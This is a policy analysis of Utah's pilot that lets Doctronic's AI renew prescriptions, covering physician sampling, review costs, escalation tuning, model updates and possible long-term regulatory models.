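**Exit plans** need the least adaptation of these tools, and one would fill a gap in Doctronic's contract. It could require the company to warn patients before their supplies run out, send their renewal history to a pharmacy or clinic they choose, and keep enough physicians available to handle renewals until patients find another prescriber.

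## Whether the conditions hold as deployments grow

Doctronic's contract does not limit how many patients its AI may serve. After the first two phases, which cover a few thousand renewals, the AI could renew any number of prescriptions under the same conditions. In March 2026, Mello predicted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of autonomous AI in medicine. Growth has been slower, and physicians probably still approve every renewal, so the Office still has time to change conditions that would work poorly on a larger scale.

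### What a 5% sample can find

In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of each month's renewals. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error in every 10,000, so about one patient a month receives a drug that could badly hurt them. Physicians would have about a 5% to 10% chance of reading such a patient's file in a given month. On average, they would read the first such file after 10 to 20 months, by which time the AI would have made 10 to 20 of these errors. They might also read the file and miss the error, especially if the patient had left out a diagnosis.

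A month in which physicians find no serious errors in 500 files would be weak reassurance, because by the rule of three it is consistent with up to 60 serious errors among the 10,000 renewals. After a year of such samples, the upper limit would still be about five a month.

Sampling is mainly useful for measuring common errors, and it measures them better as the pilot grows. If the AI made a moderate error in 1% of renewals, a sample of 500 files would contain about five examples, enough for the Office to notice. A 5% sample of 1,000 renewals would contain 50 files, with a 60% chance that none showed the error. But growth does not increase the chance that a physician will read any particular patient's file.

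Sampling may also begin earlier than the contract allows. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, although the contract requires physicians to review all of them at that stage.

### Choosing which files to read

Physicians would find more serious errors if they concentrated on the riskiest renewals. These might include renewals for blood thinners, for patients who report a new illness, and for patients whose clinic record nobody has seen. Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 renewals fall into this group and account for 60% of the serious errors, and physicians have time for 1,000 reviews. If they read all 500 risky files and a random 500 of the rest, they will read about 62% of the files with serious errors, compared with 10% if they chose all 1,000 at random.

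The method helps even if the company is bad at guessing where the errors are. If the risky group contained only 10% of the serious errors, physicians would still read about 15% of the files with serious errors. The random half is still necessary because some dangerous cases look routine and because the Office needs it to estimate the overall error rate.

Doctronic's contract requires a "structured sampling approach" but does not specify how the company picks the files. The Utah Department of Commerce described the approach to the Medical Board as random sampling. The Office could probably require targeted reviews under its existing power to add safeguards.

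Outcome data would cover every patient. Doctronic already queries the Surescripts network before a renewal, and could query it again a month or two later to see whether another clinician had changed the dose or prescribed a different drug. If this check flagged 300 of the 10,000 patients, and those 300 included seven in ten of the serious errors, physicians would find far more errors by reviewing their files than by reviewing a random 1,000. Pharmacy records do not show hospital admissions, so the Office would also need hospital or insurance data. All of this information arrives after the patient has taken the drug, so it can help protect later patients but often comes too late for the one who was harmed.

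The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, "once safety is further established". That order makes sense for cost and convenience, but hospital admissions should be measured before then because they are part of the evidence on whether the AI is safe.

### The cost of human review

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI escalated 28% of requests. If that share held, the AI would escalate about 3,900 requests in a month when it renewed 10,000. Physicians would also have to review 500 to 1,000 sampled renewals. At five minutes a case, the two tasks would take roughly 370 to 410 hours, the time of two to three full-time physicians. Escalations would account for at least 80% of the work.

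At $150 an hour, this would cost about $55,000 to $61,000 a month, while 10,000 renewals at $4 each would bring in $40,000. The hourly cost and the five minutes are guesses. Doctronic could also raise its price or accept a loss to attract patients to its video visits. But on these figures, the company would save much more by reducing escalations than by reducing the sample.

Nolla Health faces a similar problem earlier. Bruce reported that its service starts at $4.99 a month, and in the first stage two physicians must review every prescription. At such low prices, the company needs to leave the first stage before it can expect to make money, so it has a strong reason to want a high agreement rate.

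Workload also affects the quality of reviews. A physician with a long queue may spend two minutes on a file that needs ten. The Office could cap the number of reviews per hour.

The workload of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will grow too. Under its procedure, each company submits a monthly report and attends a monthly meeting to discuss it, so five clinical pilots produce 60 reports and 60 meetings a year. If the state approved a quarter of the roughly 40 new proposals it has mentioned to the Medical Board, the total would rise to 15 pilots, with 180 of each. Outside evaluators can take over some of the checking, but officials still have to decide what to do about the results.

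### Tuning the AI to escalate less

Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic has said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients a needless wait, but the AI might also stop escalating cases that need a physician.

Based on the pilot's published results, the AI escalates 280 of every 1,000 requests. Suppose Doctronic makes it less cautious, so that it approves 100 of those 280. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 70 of those 100 escalations were needless and 30 were justified.

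| Per 1,000 requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals the AI approves | 720 | 820 |
| Approvals a physician would question | 65 | 95 |
| Needless escalations | 87 | 17 |
| Agreement on approved renewals | 91% | 88% |
| Agreement on all decisions | 85% | 89% |

The overall agreement rate rises by four percentage points, but the number of questionable approvals rises by almost half. A regulator that looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the AI had improved. Doctronic's contract requires separate rates for approvals and denials, so the Office could spot the problem, at least while physicians still review every case.

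Needless escalations could also fall because the AI had improved, as Oskowitz hopes. For example, if the AI could retrieve a patient's laboratory results, it would have a good medical reason to approve a renewal that it now has to escalate.

The Office could test the new version on old cases to tell whether the AI has improved or just escalates less readily. Physicians have already judged the early escalations, so Doctronic could rerun those cases and report how many of the justified escalations the new version still makes. The Office should keep some of the cases secret, because a company could otherwise adjust the AI until it passed on those particular patients.

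The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers in its published answers to "agreed thresholds" for escalation, which implies that a company cannot raise them on its own. But Doctronic's published contract does not include the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell if they changed. The Office wrote in its data sheet, as TechTarget reported, that less caution would eventually improve access but that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

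### From renewals to first prescriptions

In less than a year, Utah went from allowing AI to renew prescriptions to allowing it to issue first prescriptions. Doctronic's AI had probably not yet issued any renewals without a physician's approval by then, so the state extended the permission to a harder task before it knew how the easier one would go without advance review.

Mello calls this kind of risk "scope creep" and compares the pilot to "the proverbial camel's nose in the tent". According to TechTarget, she argues that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes without facing the same scrutiny again.

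The state can reply that no part of the programme expands automatically. Each new set of tasks needs the regulator's signature, and Doctronic's contract bars the company from using its legal relief for any service outside its proposal. Nolla's wider authority extends only to acne creams and gels. The Office also requires any future proposal for first prescriptions to include fixed, rules-based limits that confine the AI to low-risk care.

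This is a good answer to the fear that a company could expand its own powers, but it is less convincing about additions to an existing pilot. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had left out injectable drugs for safety but hoped to add some later, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, once the system was proven safe. The formulary is attached to the contract, so a new drug would probably need a signed amendment, but the contract does not require new evidence to support one.

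The rules on medication groups could make this worse. If the Office added a GLP-1 drug to the metabolic group after that group had left phase one, physicians might never check the new drug's renewals in advance, because the group had qualified on metformin and levothyroxine. The Office could prevent this by starting a separate count for every drug it adds.

A new drug can also create a reason to relax another limit. Clinicians usually start patients on a low dose of a GLP-1 drug and raise it in steps over several months. An AI that may only renew the current dose would be of limited use to these patients, so the company could reasonably ask to let it change doses too. Even if each request is reasonable, the pilot could end up very different from the one the reviewers assessed.

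The Office writes that "nothing is excluded forever" but that it demands more evidence as the risk rises. This principle would be a stronger check if the Office published the evidence required for each step before companies applied. For instance, it could bar an AI from changing doses until 10,000 unchanged renewals had gone out without advance review and someone had followed up with the patients.

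Expansion to other states would weaken Utah's control further. Pavelle said that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona and that Texas and Wyoming had programmes similar to Utah's. Each state would have to give its own permission, but a state with little technical staff might treat Utah's approval as enough evidence. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), 11 organisations asked the federation, which represents the boards that license doctors, to press those boards to oppose AI renewals until further review. Doctronic's proposal to Utah had cited the federation as a supporter of cooperation between regulators and innovators.

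### Does a new version inherit the old one's record?

Unlike a physician who has passed an examination, Doctronic's AI could become a different system overnight if the company replaced its language model, and patients would see the same website. Any earlier agreement rate would then have been measured on a version that no longer renews prescriptions.

Doctronic's contract allows for changes to its system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted a proposal that promises "continuous system optimization" and regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters. The contract requires the company to test software separately from the live service and verify that nobody has tampered with it. It does not require Doctronic to tell the Office about a new model, repeat phase one, or report agreement rates by version.

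Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, the company must follow the methods in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Switching to a new model would therefore require an amendment if the model departed from those methods. If a proposal describes only what the AI does, the company could change the model without an amendment.

In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that independent experts verify the AI in the initial test and "every day it's in use". Daily checks could quickly catch a new version that stopped asking about pregnancy. A rise in serious errors from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 would take much longer to notice, because few of those errors would appear in any sample.

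Some of the old version's record still applies to the new version, and a company can calculate how much. Suppose the old version agreed with physicians in 98.5% of a fixed set of cases, and the new version makes a different decision in 3% of them. Even if every change were for the worse, the new version would agree with physicians in 95.5% of the cases. To find the exact figure, physicians would only have to judge the cases in which the decision changed, or 30 out of every 1,000. This works only when both versions receive the same information. A new version that asks patients different questions has to be tested in new conversations, with test patients or real ones.

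The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal method. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, it has been able to approve a device together with a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could create. If a change passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review, and the manufacturer cannot use the plan to give the device an entirely different purpose.

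A plan for Doctronic might treat changes in three ways:

- The company could update drug-interaction data after routine tests and inform the Office afterwards.
- It could introduce a new language model only after the model had passed a fixed set of old and invented cases, including every hard stop. Physicians would then check its first few hundred renewals before they went out.
- A change that let the AI adjust doses would fall outside the plan and need a new agreement.

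This would avoid the kind of open-ended review that led Upstart to leave its arrangement with the CFPB, since the company would know in advance which tests it had to pass. But such plans suit a narrow device better than a general language model. The maker of an eye scanner can measure its accuracy on a set of photographs, but a new language model may get better at recognising drug interactions and worse at noticing that a patient sounds manic, and nobody may have thought to test for the decline. According to Bressman, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model by April 2026, so it had little experience of applying its device rules to systems like Doctronic's.

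If every update required repeating every test, a company might put off correcting a known fault to avoid months of physician review. The amount of testing should therefore depend on how much the system's decisions change.

### Later patients and other platforms

An AI's rate of agreement with physicians can fall even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose it agrees with them in 98% of simple cases and 85% of complicated ones. If one in ten early cases is complicated, the overall rate is 96.7%. If the service then becomes popular with older people who take many drugs, and four in ten cases are complicated, the rate drops to 92.8%. Pavelle has noted that older Americans in particular often have several chronic conditions.

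Patients may also change what they report. Someone whose renewal was delayed because she mentioned dizziness may leave it out next time. The AI would then look more accurate because she would appear to be a routine case. Doctronic could compare each patient's answers over time and escalate cases where a symptom disappears without explanation.

The Office plans to examine effects on "specific patient populations" in later phases. It could already ask for agreement rates by age, language and number of drugs. These figures would show whether the AI had performed well with the kinds of patients it was about to serve, and the Office could keep advance review for any group with too few cases to judge.

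Each agreement limits how often a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. As more AI services arrive, patients could get around these limits by using more than one. Doctronic's identity check stops a patient from holding several Doctronic accounts but does not cover accounts with August AI or Legion Health. If two companies each allowed three 90-day renewals of sertraline, a patient could use one and then the other and go about 18 months without a visit instead of nine.

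The Surescripts check might not prevent this, because it looks for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, and another AI's renewal would have the same dose and schedule. Pharmacy records also don't show refusals, so a second company would not learn that the first had escalated the case. David Nau told Drug Topics that pharmacists see all the drugs dispensed to a patient. They are therefore the most likely people to notice, provided the patient keeps using the same pharmacy.

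Patients can already do this with human telehealth clinics, and abuse is less likely because the pilots exclude the controlled drugs that people most often seek from several prescribers. Patients who switch services for convenience and don't realise that a check-up is overdue may be more common. A shared record of AI renewals and escalations would solve the problem, but patients would lose some privacy. The Division already runs a similar database for controlled substances.

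### Extension or a new law

A pilot can last up to three years because the Utah Legislature allowed a second extension in 2026. With both extensions, Doctronic's pilot would end in October 2028. The Office expects each company to submit an annual report by the end of the 11th month. In the report, the company may request an extension, a change in the law, or both, but it must justify each request.

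An extension is the easiest choice when the evidence is incomplete. Doctronic's pilot spent at least its first nine months in phase one, so an initial 12-month term was too short to learn much about the later phases. But repeated extensions give patients time to start relying on the service. By the third year, legislators might have to choose between approving it on weak evidence and taking it away from thousands of people.

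Legislators could instead write a permanent statute, which would apply the same rules to every company and be debated publicly first. But statutes change slowly. A law that required a 98% agreement rate with physicians might look sensible in 2027, but two years later that rate might be too low or measure the wrong thing. Legislators could leave such numbers to the Division and put only the main duties in the statute, such as liability, insurance and independent audits.

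The draft the Office posted in November would require a mitigation agreement for any AI that takes a clinical action before a clinician reviews it. If legislators adopted that rule and kept the three-year limit, even a company with an excellent record would have to stop or return to having clinicians review actions in advance once its extensions ran out. Utah's legal sandbox also went years without a way for successful providers to leave with an ordinary licence.

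### The case for licensing AI

Bressman argues for a licence instead. He thinks device regulation works for software with one narrow use, such as a program that reads scans. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, adjust doses and advise patients, so he would regulate it more like a clinician. Medical licensing requires training and tests of competence at the start, then supervision and further education. He thinks this suits a system with broad and changing abilities.

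Bressman compares Utah's approach to American medicine in the late nineteenth century, when poorly trained practitioners competed with sellers of dubious remedies. States responded by introducing licensing. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, exposed large differences in their quality and led to common standards. States still issue medical licences, but they rely on similar requirements set by national bodies. He wants the same for AI, with a central authority and an agreed list of abilities that a system must demonstrate before it treats anyone.

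He writes that an ordinary exam for doctors would not be enough, because generative models can do very well on test questions and still fail with patients. They may invent facts, tell people what they want to hear, or give different answers to the same case. A licensing test would have to measure these faults directly. For prescription renewals, it might include a patient who insists her drug is fine while describing symptoms of mania.

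His argument for common standards is strong, since Legion has a numerical pass mark and Doctronic does not. His comparison with a doctor is weaker. A physician's dangerous habit harms only that physician's patients, but an AI repeats the same mistake with everyone who uses it. A careless physician risks a career, whereas a company that loses one model's licence could apply with another. A medical licence also covers one person, while an AI can be changed after it is licensed, so regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test.

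Licensing could also reduce access. The reforms after the Flexner Report closed many medical schools, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors. Expensive national tests might similarly exclude small companies that could serve rural patients well. Bressman would presumably reply that patients do not benefit from easy access to an unsafe prescriber, but the cost of the tests would still affect who could offer the service.

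### The Office's four models

In slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah listed four possible long-term systems, which it called "regulatory hypotheses", and asked the board to help evaluate them.

The first is collaborative practice, in which the AI works under a physician's oversight. Some states have long used a similar arrangement for nurse practitioners. The Office already describes the pilots partly in these terms in its published answers, saying that a physician approves each renewal directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". This model is the easiest to fit into existing law and could give patients a doctor who is responsible for their care. But at 10,000 renewals a month, the doctor would in practice supervise a protocol and see few of the patients, and could end up being paid just to sign off. Utah would also have to stop protecting Doctronic's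 named prescribers from discipline.

Under the physician licensure model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would enforce the rules afterwards. Doctronic's first two phases already resemble a residency, since physicians check all of the AI's work. But the licensure model depends on an FDA evaluation that does not yet exist for prescribing AI. The FDA's August discussion paper shows some interest in such systems, but a state cannot adopt the model until the agency agrees to provide the evaluation.

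A clinical trial framework, which would require evidence from structured, monitored trials, is the only one of the four designed mainly to find out whether patients do better or worse with the AI. Growth makes it more practical. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000. At 10,000 new patients a month, they could fill both groups in about five months. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 in each group, which is almost certainly too many for Utah. The company might also replace the model before the trial finished. A trial therefore works best for common outcomes, such as blood pressure and gaps in treatment.

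Under the fourth model, AI lifecycle management, the state would monitor an AI from development through each later version for harm, bias and declining performance. This addresses changes in the AI and its patients more directly than the other three models do. But regulators would need engineers and statisticians as well as clinicians, and without independent access to hospital and pharmacy data they would still depend on what companies told them. Monitoring also doesn't settle how well an AI must perform before it is used on patients or which professional is responsible for its mistakes, so the state would have to combine it with at least one of the other models.
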